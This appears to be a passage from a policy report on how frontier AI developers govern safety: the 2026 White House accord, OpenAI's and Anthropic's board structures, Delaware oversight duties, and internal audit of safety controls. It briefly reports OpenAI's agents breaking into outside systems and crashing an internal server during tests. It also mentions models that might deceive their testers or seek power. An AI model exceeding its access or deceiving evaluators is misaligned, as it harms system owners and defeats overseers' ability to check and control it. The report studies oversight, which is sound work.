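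The accord's structure closely resembles Commitment 8 of the EU's code, including the board committee and the separate assurance. Meta refused the code but signed the accord, so it evidently did not object to the idea of such a structure. A government that had trouble getting one set of rules accepted might find it easier to start with the other.

The accord recommends the four layers, saying that companies "should" adopt them, although Free Press Journal describes the document as mandating them. It has no penalty, and Mascellino notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that he suggested a committee of about ten people to watch over it and promised to name someone to oversee it. Within a week he had announced a Super Intelligence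 Force, which *Trump Unveils New Super Intelligence Force After White House Accord* (Clark, 2026) describes as leading American efforts on AI. When one body both leads a national effort and inspects the companies in it, inspection tends to suffer, as it did with Japan's nuclear regulator.

| | EU AI Act and code | California | New York | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it specify who oversees safety in the firm? | Yes, in the voluntary code | No, the firm describes its own arrangements | No, it largely follows California | Yes, including an independent board committee |
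| Does it cover internal use? | Partly, and lawyers can dispute how far | Yes, by name | Yes, it largely follows California | Only by implication |
| Who can enforce it? | The European Commission, for the Act | The state's attorney general | The state's attorney general | Nobody |
| What is the highest fine? | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, if higher | $1 million per violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | None |

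### How firms kept their last promises to the White House

American developers had made similar promises before. In July 2023 seven companies agreed to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), and nine more joined over the following year. The eight commitments included testing models internally and externally before release, protecting model weights, helping outsiders report security flaws, and marking AI-generated content. None of them covered boards or auditors.

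In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into a detailed scoring rubric and graded all 16 companies on what each had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, but the average was only a little over half. Companies did worst on securing model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

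The study measured public evidence, so a zero for weight security does not prove that a company left its weights unprotected. A firm may have good reasons not to describe its defences to potential thieves. But outsiders can't tell a secretive firm with strong security from a careless one, and the commitments gave nobody the right to check. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend that companies making public commitments disclose how they are meeting them, in a form that others can verify.

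Five of the six companies behind the accord, all but xAI, also made the 2023 commitments. Compliance with the new promises may be even harder to score. A company can announce who sits on a board committee, but outsiders won't know whether the committee received a worrying report or how it responded. However, the accord calls for an outside auditor to assess the controls, which is more than the 2023 commitments required once a model was on sale.

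### Supporters, critics and the months since

Supporters see the accord as the companies accepting responsibility. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, used almost those words. Trump also argued that outsiders would find it very hard to get into such complex models. That is a fair description of the problem, but the accord's third layer relies on outsiders getting into them.

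Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the framework a positive step in many ways but lists questions it leaves unanswered. One advantage of the framework is speed. Six competitors agreed on a common structure in one day, whereas the EU spent years on its Act, and a company that wants to set up the four layers can begin at once.

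Critics doubt that firms will keep their promises when doing so becomes expensive. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told National Public Radio that only strong legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the harm. A New York Times report on the day of the signing strengthened the case for his view. It said that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the firm's models began breaking into outside systems. Under the accord, the people who gave those warnings might have been able to take them to a board committee. But the same executives would have decided how to set up that process, and would have faced no penalty for neglecting it.

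A dispute in Canada raises a similar problem. OpenAI banned a user months before she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge. Plaintiffs suing the company allege that some staff wanted to alert the police and that its leaders overruled them, while OpenAI maintains that her activity did not meet its threshold for a referral at the time. It later promised the Canadian government to change its practice. In CIVICUS Lens' *AI GOVERNANCE* (2026), the researcher Caio Machado points out that OpenAI can change the threshold again and that no independent body can review its decisions or penalise it. He was discussing that promise, but his objection also applies to the accord.

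Zuckerberg and Amodei each described the accord as a start, and its text suggests that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps". The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Like the OECD's revised questions, these could supply the detail a law would need.

The clearest example of restraint by a signatory since September has been Anthropic's pause in November. The accord did not require the pause, so it is weak evidence that the accord changed anything. Stronger evidence would be a company delaying a release against its chief executive's wishes because its auditor or board committee objected. Outsiders would probably learn of this only if the company disclosed it or someone inside reported it.

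Other laws may give the promises some force in the meantime. American consumer law prohibits deceptive claims, and securities law penalises companies that mislead investors. A developer that advertised an independent audit it had never commissioned could face a claim under either. Anthropic's prospectus for its planned public share sale warned of significant and unpredictable legal claims. Consumer and securities law would punish a false statement about a board committee, but they wouldn't require a firm to have one.

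## The power to stop a release: charters, trusts and board committees

Some frontier developers already have bodies that could, on paper, stop their managers from releasing a model. OpenAI has a safety committee within the nonprofit foundation that controls the company. Anthropic has a trust that exerts influence less directly, by choosing most of the company's directors.

Such a body needs the legal right to stop a release, enough information to know when to use that right, and independence from the people who gain by going ahead. Having one of these doesn't guarantee the others. An engineer who has seen a worrying test result has information but usually no right to stop anything. A founder with most of the votes has the right but might lose billions from a delay. A professor on an outside panel may be completely independent but know no more about the model than the public does.

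### Ethics boards and board committees

Companies use the name "ethics board" for bodies with very different powers. Most only advise, and managers are free to ignore them. Their members may be outside experts or the firm's own staff. A committee of the board of directors, by contrast, consists of directors, who owe legal duties to the company, and the full board can delegate its powers to them. If such a committee has the power to refuse a release, its refusal is the company's decision, and an executive who went ahead anyway would be acting without authority.

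Some advisory boards have failed publicly. In 2019 Google closed its new external advisory council on AI about a week after announcing it, following protests over two of the members. Board members can embarrass a company by resigning, but each can do so only once. At Axon, which makes Taser weapons, nine of the eleven members of an ethics board resigned in 2022 after the company announced, without consulting them, plans for Taser-carrying drones in schools.

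An outside body can gain real power over a company through a contract or by holding shares. Meta's Oversight Board can overrule the company on individual Facebook and Instagram posts because Meta agreed to be bound by its decisions, but it has no such power over the release of AI models. Purely advisory boards can also help, because they can include specialists who would not have time to be directors. They would probably help most by advising a committee that has the power to block a release.

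### A legal right that did not hold

In 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled the whole business and could dismiss its chief executive. On 17 November it dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave, and Microsoft, which had invested billions in OpenAI and supplied its computing power, offered to hire them. Altman returned four days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*).

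The board lost because it couldn't run the company without employees and a partner who were free to leave, not because a court overturned the dismissal. Many employees also stood to lose money, since they expected to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The directors gave them very little explanation, so they had little reason to accept that loss.

The board had also lacked information. Helen Toner, one of the four directors who voted for the dismissal, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. It had the power to dismiss the chief executive, but nobody had consulted it about the company's most important release.

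An independent review later found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about safety, had led to the dismissal, so the episode didn't directly test whether a board can stop a dangerous model. Employees might have reacted differently if the directors had asked for a six-week delay and explained what the model could do. But the episode does suggest that dismissing the chief executive is a poor way to control releases, because it puts the whole company at risk. Staff and investors would have to accept much less if the board used a power to delay a single model.

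### OpenAI's safety committee

OpenAI now has a body with that narrower power. In October 2025 it turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, which holds about 26 per cent of the shares. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, agreed not to object if OpenAI met certain conditions. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records California's conditions.

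Under the memorandum, the foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. Its Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards, up to halting a model's release, even if the model falls within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. On safety and security, the directors must consider only the company's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not shareholders' financial interests. Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation would have to balance the two.

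Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor quoted in Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), said the deal envisioned a "pretty active role" for the committee. How active that role is depends partly on whether the committee must review each release. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Stokel-Walker reports, the chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision on whether a model is safe enough to release. The memorandum also calls for a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety. That could mean the company needs the committee's approval before it acts, or only that the committee can block an action.

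The committee seems to review models before release. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Altman that it had formally requested a delay twice and had caused other delays by asking for more data before its final review. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, reports this testimony and says he added that nobody pushed back. This is some of the best public evidence that a committee overseeing a frontier developer has changed the timing of a release. But outsiders don't know what the committee had found or how long the delays lasted, and a delay that managers hardly minded would be a weak test of its power.

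The committee's chair may attend all meetings of the company's board and board committees. The chair also receives whatever the board regularly receives, plus anything else the board gets about AI safety. However, these provisions don't entitle the chair to information that managers keep from the board.

The break-ins by OpenAI's agents in 2026 show how much this could matter. According to Not For Private Gain, staff linked suspicious activity to one of the company's tests on 27 June but advised that stopping the test "was not required". After agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company patched it and resumed testing on 7 July. The public doesn't know whether anyone told the committee. These decisions concerned testing, while the committee's clearest power is over releases. The committee also oversees model development, so it could probably have claimed a say, but OpenAI has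 not published how it interprets "safety and security".

Even with full access, the committee might struggle to use the information it received. Its members are part-time, and the campaign found no public evidence that the foundation has staff dedicated to overseeing the company.

The committee's independence is also incomplete. Kolter sits only on the foundation's board. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the foundation had a year to ensure that at least one other director did not sit on the company's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the foundation's board on those terms in September 2026. Most of the other directors sit on both boards. Ellen Aprill, a tax law professor, told Stokel-Walker that with such an overlap "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

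The foundation has its own financial interest, because its stake in the company is worth close to $200 billion and pays for its charitable work. A director with no shares might still hesitate to delay a model whose sales would fund the foundation's grants. The duty to consider only the mission is meant to remove such temptations, though it's hard to prove a director's motives.

The foundation's board also has considerable power over the rules. It must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before consenting to certain changes, such as losing its right to appoint the company's directors. The memorandum also requires notice before a material change to the safety committee's authority, but sets no minimum period. The attorney general can take a dispute to court but has no express veto over such a change. The foundation's board could even give up its controlling shares.

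### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its public sale of shares in November, describes the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust holds a single share that pays nothing but lets the trustees elect and remove a majority of the directors. The original plan was for the trust to choose one of five directors at first and eventually three, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). It now chooses four of seven.

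Anthropic says in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it designed the arrangements to insulate the trustees from any financial interest in the company. The trust has five seats, one of which was empty in October 2026. The trustees then included Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. Trustees elect their own successors. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that choosing five people for this job was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He also noted that the founders had helped to choose the first trustees, which raises a question about the trustees' independence.

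Anthropic's seven co-founders have their own special share, which carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose. These votes are separate from the trust's power over board seats, so the two can't meaningfully be added together.

The trust's directors hold four of the board's seven seats, so they can outvote the other three if they all agree. If one of them sides with the other three, the rest lose by four votes to three. If one of their seats is empty, the vote can tie at three each, and the chief executive, who is also a director, can break the tie unless he has a conflict of interest. One of their seats was empty in early October 2026, when *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) described the company's rules before the share sale. The director had resigned in May and the trust had not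 yet replaced him. For about five months, then, the trust's remaining directors could all have voted to delay a model and lost.

In a general vote, the founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes, so they can outvote all other shareholders combined. However, Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that if most of the founders can't agree on how to vote, their votes are split in the same proportion as the public's. If 60 per cent of the public's votes favour a proposal, for example, 60 per cent of the founders' votes do too, so public shareholders decide the result. The founders lose their 50.1 per cent once the group that holds it has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

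Founders' voting control can protect safety decisions from investors. Anthropic paused the release of new advanced models eleven days after its shares began trading, and public shareholders who disliked the pause could not have outvoted the founders. They also could not outvote founders who wanted to release a model too early.

The trust's power to restrain the founders depends on whether anyone can overrule it. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it described a failsafe that would let a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. This is reasonable, since the trustees otherwise answer to almost nobody. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. If that is right, the executives whom the trust's directors supervise can help override it. In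 October, loops noted that the trust agreement was not public, which made it difficult for outsiders to judge how secure the trustees were.

A more basic doubt is whether a release has to reach the board at all. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit mandate for this in the prospectus. According to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026), the prospectus denies the trust any authority over day-to-day management or strategy. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) describes the trust as able to stop company decisions, but presumably it would have to do so through the directors it appoints. The trust gets advance notice of some major actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. It could also replace directors who let it down, but that would probably take far longer than releasing a model.

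| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who normally decides on a release? | The chief executive or someone he designates | Company executives |
| Who else could stop it? | The foundation's safety committee | A majority of directors, if the decision reaches them |
| Who chooses the directors? | The foundation | The trust chooses four and the founders normally decide the other three |
| How independent is the overseer? | Two foundation directors are not on the company's board, but the foundation owns a large stake | Trustees have no financial interest, but founders helped to choose the first ones |
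| Who can change the arrangement? | Mainly the foundation's board, with notice to California's attorney general for some changes | Founders and employees together could overrule the trust, on Mowshowitz's reading |

The right to stop a release is clearer at OpenAI, but Anthropic's trustees have fewer financial reasons to allow one. Both companies' published rules are weakest on information.

### Google, Meta, xAI and Zhipu

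At several other developers, founders have so much control that a board could hardly resist them for long. Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's chief executive and chairman and holds a majority of the votes, so he could replace directors who blocked a release. Google's founders hold about half the votes in its parent company, Alphabet. Google DeepMind, Alphabet's main AI laboratory, has an internal council that can recommend whether to continue developing or releasing a model, and another that deals with extreme risks. Both may be influential, but no published document gives either the right to overrule management.

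Elon Musk's company xAI started as a public benefit corporation in Nevada and gave up that status in 2024. Shareholders can therefore drop a public purpose if nobody outside the company has to consent. Google, Meta and xAI have since signed the White House accord, which calls for an independent board committee.

The Chinese developer Zhipu listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. The exchange's rules require listed companies to have at least three independent directors and an audit committee, mainly to protect investors, but don't require anyone to approve the release of a model.

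### What Delaware law expects of directors

Directors may have a duty to watch over safety even if the company's documents barely mention it. OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware companies, and Delaware courts have developed a duty of oversight, usually named after *Caremark*, a 1996 case in which shareholders sued the directors of a health-care company over its employees' violations of the law. Directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings serious problems to their attention, and they must not knowingly ignore the warnings it produces. Shareholders rarely win such cases because they have to show that the directors acted in bad faith, not just carelessly.

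*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) came closer to the problem of AI safety. Blue Bell, an American ice-cream maker, sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. According to the shareholders' complaint, the board had no food safety committee, no regular discussion of the subject and no procedure for making managers pass on warnings, although they had received several. The directors pointed out that the company had safety manuals and underwent government inspections. The Delaware Supreme Court still let the lawsuit proceed. The court reasoned that food safety was "mission critical" for a company that only made ice cream, so the board needed its own system for monitoring it.

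The reasoning in the Blue Bell case applies fairly well to a company whose main business is frontier models. If its board never received regular reports on dangerous abilities or serious incidents, its directors would have trouble explaining why. They could face liability even if the safety team had done its job well, because Blue Bell's managers had safety procedures too.

*Marchand* does much less to control the release decision itself. If directors heard the evidence, discussed it and approved the release anyway, a court would usually respect their business judgement. Oversight cases also tend to come after the harm, and shareholders bring them on the company's behalf, so any damages normally go to the company rather than the people it injured. Delaware lets shareholders sue a public benefit corporation for failing to balance profit against its purpose, but only if they hold at least 2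 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. People harmed by the company's model can't use that right if they own no shares.

Public rules can strengthen directors' duty of oversight. Delaware courts take oversight claims most seriously when a company has broken the law, and are much more reluctant to punish directors for taking a business risk that turned out badly. If directors of a large frontier developer ignored repeated breaches of its safety framework, they would now be ignoring violations of California law, which is closer to the kind of failure at issue in *Caremark*.

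### Can a good board replace public rules?

Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, discussed Anthropic's prospectus with Frazier (2026) in *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*. He has been sceptical of corporate self-governance since the OpenAI crisis. In *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023), he argued that even inventive company structures would have trouble restraining the profit motive. A developer needs huge amounts of capital and scarce talent, and most of the people who provide them expect a return. Making directors independent of those people also makes the directors hard to hold to account. Tallarita concluded that companies' own governance could not replace public regulation.

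The events of November 2023 support him on the first point. OpenAI's board had unusually strong legal rights, and it still gave way to staff and a partner with money at stake. The two delays Kolter described point the other way, but they are much weaker evidence because nobody has shown that either did the company much harm.

Leo Strine, who wrote the court's opinion in *Marchand* as chief justice of Delaware, also wants strong public rules. *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future* (Strine, 2025) points to tobacco, asbestos and leaded gasoline, whose sellers often made large profits for shareholders without paying for all the harm they caused. Strine compares business to a football match with a weak referee, where even the cleanest players start committing fouls to keep up. He would initially make companies pay for harm from their AI without requiring victims to prove fault. If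 a subsidiary couldn't pay, liability would pass up the chain of ownership to a company that could.

But Strine treats a company's internal governance as something to improve alongside regulation, and liability is one way to connect the two. If the company will have to pay for the harm it causes, directors who care only about shareholders have a financial reason to listen to the safety team. This works less well for catastrophes. A company worth $1 trillion can't pay for $10 trillion of damage, so its shareholders would bear at most a tenth of the loss. For harm on that scale, someone has to be able to stop the decision beforehand. Strine also expects dangerous AI to be dangerous everywhere, wherever the company is chartered, and suggests that the EU, the United States and other OECD countries may have to cooperate.

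Ferreras doubts that outside regulators can keep up and would instead give workers a chamber with a veto. In a sense OpenAI's employees had a veto in 2023, and they used it to bring back the chief executive, Altman. This raises a doubt about her proposal, because employees who own shares may want a profitable release as much as investors do. But the episode isn't a fair test, because the employees had no formal part in the decision, had little information, and had to choose between reinstating Altman and possibly losing the company. Workers who had seen the evidence and could vote on a short delay might well choose differently.

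Tallarita makes a strong argument against leaving safety to companies, but it doesn't count against a law that requires companies to have a committee with real powers. A regulator can't attend every meeting where someone decides to keep testing a model, but a committee inside the firm can at least hear about the decision the same day. The law would have to protect the committee's written charter.

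### What the committee's charter would need

The wording below is a possible starting point. It borrows from OpenAI's memorandum and tries to fill some of its gaps.

| Clause | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Mandate | The committee may refuse or delay the training, internal use or release of a frontier model, or attach conditions to it. It considers only safety. |
| Trigger | Managers must obtain the committee's written consent before each of these steps. If it is unclear whether a model is covered, the committee decides. |
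| Information | The committee may see any safety record and speak to any employee without a manager present. |
| Budget | The committee hires its own staff and advisers. The company may not cut their budget during the year. |
| Removal | Members serve fixed terms and own no shares in the company. Nobody may dismiss them early except for misconduct, with published reasons. |
| Amendment | A change takes effect 60 days after notice to the regulator and does not apply to a model already under review. |

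Requiring the committee's written consent would remove the ambiguity in OpenAI's "approval right", because silence would count as a no. The company would reasonably worry that the committee might never answer, so the charter could give it 15 working days from receiving a complete file to reply with reasons. The charter could also let managers install an urgent security fix before getting consent, as long as they report it within a day. Stopping a training run halfway wastes expensive computing time, so it would make sense for the committee to agree in advance on which findings should stop one.

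The right to information should include direct reports from internal audit, and staff should be able to take objections directly to the committee. The committee would need its own staff to review this material, which a frontier developer could easily afford. Twenty specialists at $1 million a year each would cost $20 million, or about 0.1 per cent of the $16.8 billion in revenue that Mowshowitz reports for Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026.

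Protection from removal would not have saved OpenAI's board in 2023, because employees and Microsoft could leave whatever the charter said. Letting the committee publish a short statement of its reasons might help, provided it left out trade secrets and details useful to an attacker. Staff and investors who knew why a release was delayed would be less likely to assume that directors had acted arbitrarily.

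The amendment clause may be the most important, because whoever can rewrite the charter can cancel everything else in it. Even if a charter with the wording above had protected Anthropic's entry-level researcher threshold, the company could still have dropped it in February 2026, except for a model the committee was still reviewing. Requiring the regulator's consent would be stronger than requiring notice, but it would need a law that allows the regulator to refuse. That is more power than California's attorney general obtained from OpenAI.

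## Internal audit: checking that safety controls work

A committee that can refuse a release can still make bad decisions if the reports it reads are wrong. The established remedy in large companies is internal audit, a team within the firm that is independent of management, checks governance and controls, and reports to the board. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) argues that AI companies should adopt it too. At the time, no frontier developer seemed to have one.

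A control is any step that should prevent or catch a problem, such as a filter that blocks questions about nerve agents or a rule that two people must approve access to model weights. Internal auditors collect evidence on whether these controls work, but don't run them. They give the board assurance, which is the profession's term for an evidence-backed statement that governance and controls work as intended.

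By "internal audit", Schuett means audits in which the auditors report directly to the board, usually through its audit committee. People also use the term more loosely, for any audit by a company's own staff, such as when a safety engineer checks a colleague's test and reports the result to the head of research. That check may be useful, but the board hears about it only through management.

### Who runs a control and who checks it

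Companies often divide this work using the three lines model from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body. The table applies it to an AI model with worrying hacking abilities.

| Role | Who might do it at a frontier developer | What the board might learn from them |
|---|---|---|
| First line: does the work and runs the controls | Research and product teams | The model now refuses most requests for help with attacks |
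| Second line: advises and challenges those teams | A chief risk officer and safety staff | The remaining risk is low enough for release |
| Third line: checks whether all of this works | Internal audit | The safety staff tested an older version of the model |
| Outside the firm | External assessors and regulators | An outside team got past the safeguards in two days |

Risk management and internal audit are easy to confuse because both report on risk. A chief risk officer tells the board how large the risk is, while the head of internal audit tells it how far to trust that estimate. Model evaluation is narrower: it measures what a model can do or how it behaves. An accurate evaluation is little help if nobody passes on the result, so an internal auditor would also check for that failure.

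External auditors do similar work but belong to another organisation, so they are more independent. However, they usually know less about the firm and leave when the job is finished. Embedded assessors, whose staff have ongoing access similar to an employee's, fall in between.

The division of labour is less clear in AI companies. If one safety team designs the tests, helps build the safeguards and advises on the release, it is partly judging its own work. Schuett notes that the people who develop a model often run its evaluations as well. Even a clear division does not guarantee that controls work, since many banks had three lines of defence on paper before the financial crisis of 2007–08.

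### What auditors could add at an AI developer

Internal auditors could help address weaknesses in a developer's safety tests. A developer may never have tested for some dangerous ability, so Schuett suggests that auditors examine how it chooses its tests and find out what other developers test for. Laboratory results may also be a poor guide to how a model behaves in use. Auditors could try to predict later results from early ones, which would show how much to rely on the early ones.

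Bias is harder to deal with. Researchers who want to release a model may play down a bad result without noticing. An auditor could sit in on the discussion and question them. A model might also deceive its testers. Auditors with enough technical skill could test for that themselves, but most internal auditors don't have that skill.

Schuett also wants auditors to check whether a firm follows its own safety framework, because a pause is expensive and staff are therefore tempted to apply the framework loosely. Auditors could attend meetings, interview staff and read documents to find out whether people apply it in practice or only on paper. This is a direct test for decoupling, and internal auditors can repeat it far more easily than a visiting inspector.

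Staff who are worried about a model could also take their concerns to internal audit, which is independent of their managers and can report directly to the board. Schuett gives the example of an engineer who thinks a model shows early signs of seeking power, and whose research lead threatens to fire anyone who speaks up. The auditors could take the case to the board without the information leaving the company.

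It is less clear what internal audit would have changed when OpenAI's board lost trust in its chief executive in 2023. Schuett does not claim that auditors would have prevented the crisis. If the board had heard from auditors regularly, it might have had better evidence for its decision, or might never have lost trust.

Internal audit would also slow developers down. OpenAI spent six months on safety research and testing before it released GPT-4 in 2023. Schuett thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws in the risk assessment, and that correcting them could have added weeks or months. He argues that haste can be expensive too, since Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value after its Bard chatbot made mistakes in a public demonstration. That example is weak support for safety audits, because investors were reacting to an embarrassing product that a safety audit might well have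 passed.

Schuett also concedes that managers can capture the auditors. Executives may informally influence an audit team that officially reports to the board. For example, an auditor who hopes for a research job at the same company has a reason not to annoy the head of research. It would help if the board set the auditors' pay and budget and only the board could dismiss their leader. Schuett doesn't expect any arrangement to solve the problem permanently, so he wants external assessors as well.

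The greatest practical difficulty may be finding qualified people. Few candidates understand both frontier AI and auditing, and auditors have traditionally concentrated on finance. Schuett suggests training some auditors in AI and some AI governance experts in auditing. Developers can afford to do both, but there would still be no established method for auditing frontier AI safety. The auditors would also be checking controls against frameworks that the firm keeps rewriting.

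### Models, systems and decisions

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) discusses the practical choices that Schuett left open. The most basic is what to examine, which can be the model itself, the technical and organisational systems around it, or the people and procedures that govern its use.

| What the auditors examine | Example of a question | How long do the findings last? | Cost and disruption | What could the audit miss? |
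|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Do the filters still block harmful answers when users try to get round them? | Shortest | High | Whether a thief could copy the model's weights |
| The systems around it | Would staff notice that someone was misusing the model, and could they stop it? | Longer | Medium | How often users get past the filters |
| Governance | Did the right people approve the release, and what did they know? | Longest | Low | Whether the technical safeguards work |

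Gomez and colleagues expect findings about governance to stay valid longest because companies reassign decision-making authority much less often than they change their models. Suppose auditors confirm in January that a model's filters block 99 per cent of harmful requests, and that only the safety committee can approve a release. In February users discover a new way past the filters, and in March the firm retrains the model. The 99 per cent figure is no longer reliable, but the approval rule probably still stands.

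This seems right about formal rules, although AI companies change those quickly too. Since late 2025, OpenAI has restructured and Anthropic has rewritten its main safety commitments. Gomez and colleagues mention that Anthropic doubled its workforce to 1,300 by 2025, and that new teams can disrupt procedures well before the next audit. A rule can also outlast the practice behind it, as when a committee keeps its right to refuse a release but stops reading the test reports. Findings about who has authority should therefore stay accurate longer than findings about how they use it.

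A governance audit can also reach an accurate but useless conclusion. Before the 2017 data breach at Equifax, an American credit-reporting company, the firm had written risk registers and incident-handling policies. It still left a known software flaw unpatched, and attackers got in through it. An auditor who had read only the policies might have been satisfied. Gomez and colleagues therefore see value in combining all the levels, which costs the most but gives auditors a chance to notice when a policy is sound but the safeguard under it is broken.

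To decide where to start, auditors list the firm's main risks and trace how each could lead to harm. Each control along the way is something to audit. For a cyberattack that a model makes possible, these controls might include the test for hacking ability, the release decision, the filters, the monitoring of users and the firm's response to an incident. The head of internal audit then proposes a plan, which the board approves.

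In one illustrative plan, auditors spend 100 days on the tests for hacking ability, 100 on the filters and 80 on incident response. Those three audits alone would take one person more than a working year. An internal audit team at a frontier developer would therefore need several people, but it would still be very small compared with the research staff.

### Staffing, timing and access to secrets

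A firm can employ its own auditors, hire an outside company to do the whole job, or combine the two. Its own auditors get to know the organisation and can work with sensitive material on the premises, but outsiders may doubt that the firm can assess itself impartially. An outside company can start quickly and looks more independent, but it knows less about the firm, may be selling it other services, and would need access to secrets that a developer has good reason to protect.

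Gomez and colleagues favour an in-house head of internal audit who can bring in specialists. The head decides what each specialist sees, so an outside expert might examine a test method without seeing the model's weights. A firm can also change the arrangement as it grows. The British bank Monzo outsourced all of its internal audit in 2018, then shared the work with outsiders, and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

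The timing of audits is a harder problem. The IIA's standards require auditors to reassess a company's risks at least once a year. Companies typically audit high-risk areas annually and low-risk ones every two or three years. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models appear about every 110 days, so three could come out between one annual audit and the next. Risks can change just as fast. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that criminals had used its model to carry out cyberattacks that people still directed closely. By November it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did most of the work.

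Auditing everything more often would wear out the staff who answer the auditors' questions. Gomez and colleagues suggest keeping governance audits annual, auditing fast-changing areas more often, and carrying out short unscheduled reviews after an incident. Even these short reviews take six to eight weeks, which is slow for AI. If auditors had begun one when OpenAI's engineers first noticed unauthorised traffic from the company's agents in May 2026, they might not have finished until July.

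Software can check some controls continuously, for example by raising an alarm whenever a model goes live without a signed approval. But people still have to check the software and read its alarms, and Anthropic's staff already read only a tiny fraction of the agent records that the company's monitors flag.

Auditors normally have a right to see anything they need, which is risky at a frontier developer because leaked model weights could do enormous damage. However, a governance audit needs much less dangerous material. Auditors can learn who is supposed to make decisions from organisation charts and board minutes, and what people did in practice from interviews and incident records.

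Auditors need the interviews and incident records most. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Boeing, where audits found that staff had failed to follow the company's written procedures for building the 737 MAX aircraft. Auditors who had read only the procedures would have missed this.

Some audits require access to technical secrets. A firm can then let auditors work in a sealed environment that prevents copying, or give them brief access and record what they do. If it still withholds too much, the auditors should give the board only what the profession calls limited assurance, and explain what they couldn't check. Even if the board learns little about the model, it learns the important fact that its managers withheld information the auditors needed.

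### Twelve releases and three missing reviews

An invented example shows how much a simple audit can find. A developer releases 12 models or major updates in a year, and its safety framework requires a review before each one. Three of the releases bypass the review. Auditors who don't know this examine four of the 12 releases, chosen at random.

If three of 12 releases bypassed the review and auditors examine four at random, the chance that the first one they choose went through the review is 9 in 12. If it did, the chance for the next is 8 in 11, then 7 in 10 and 6 in 9. Multiplying these shows that the auditors would miss all three bypassed reviews about a quarter of the time, and might then tell the board that the control works. If they examined eight releases, they would miss all three only about 2 per cent of the time.

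A single bypass is harder to catch. If only one of the 12 releases had skipped the review, auditors who checked four would miss it two times in three, and those who checked eight would miss it one time in three. With AI, that one release could be the dangerous one. Sampling makes sense for a bank with a million loans, but a developer's auditors could examine all 12 releases.

Examining every release on the list is enough only if the list is complete. Managers might have left out a major update because they classed it as minor, or a new model because they gave it to staff but the firm never released it. So the auditors shouldn't rely on a list from the managers whose work they are checking. They could compile their own from records of computing use and of who had access to which model.

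For each release, the auditors could check whether the review happened beforehand, whether the reviewers had the test results, and whether anyone objected. If a manager overruled an objection, the auditors could identify the manager and the reason given. With these checks, they could answer most questions about whether a safety committee has the information and authority it needs.

The audit would not show whether the committee's decision was right. Suppose the committee read a thorough report on one of the nine reviewed models, argued about it for two hours and approved it, and the model later helped someone carry out a serious attack. The audit would find full compliance, and one bad outcome can't show whether the committee judged badly or made a sensible decision and was unlucky.

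Auditors can assess the quality of a decision a little more directly. They could check whether the committee's reasons fit the evidence it had at the time, and whether it has ever delayed a release or asked for more tests. They could also compare its predictions about each model with what happened afterwards, though at 12 releases a year it would take a long time to tell skill from luck.

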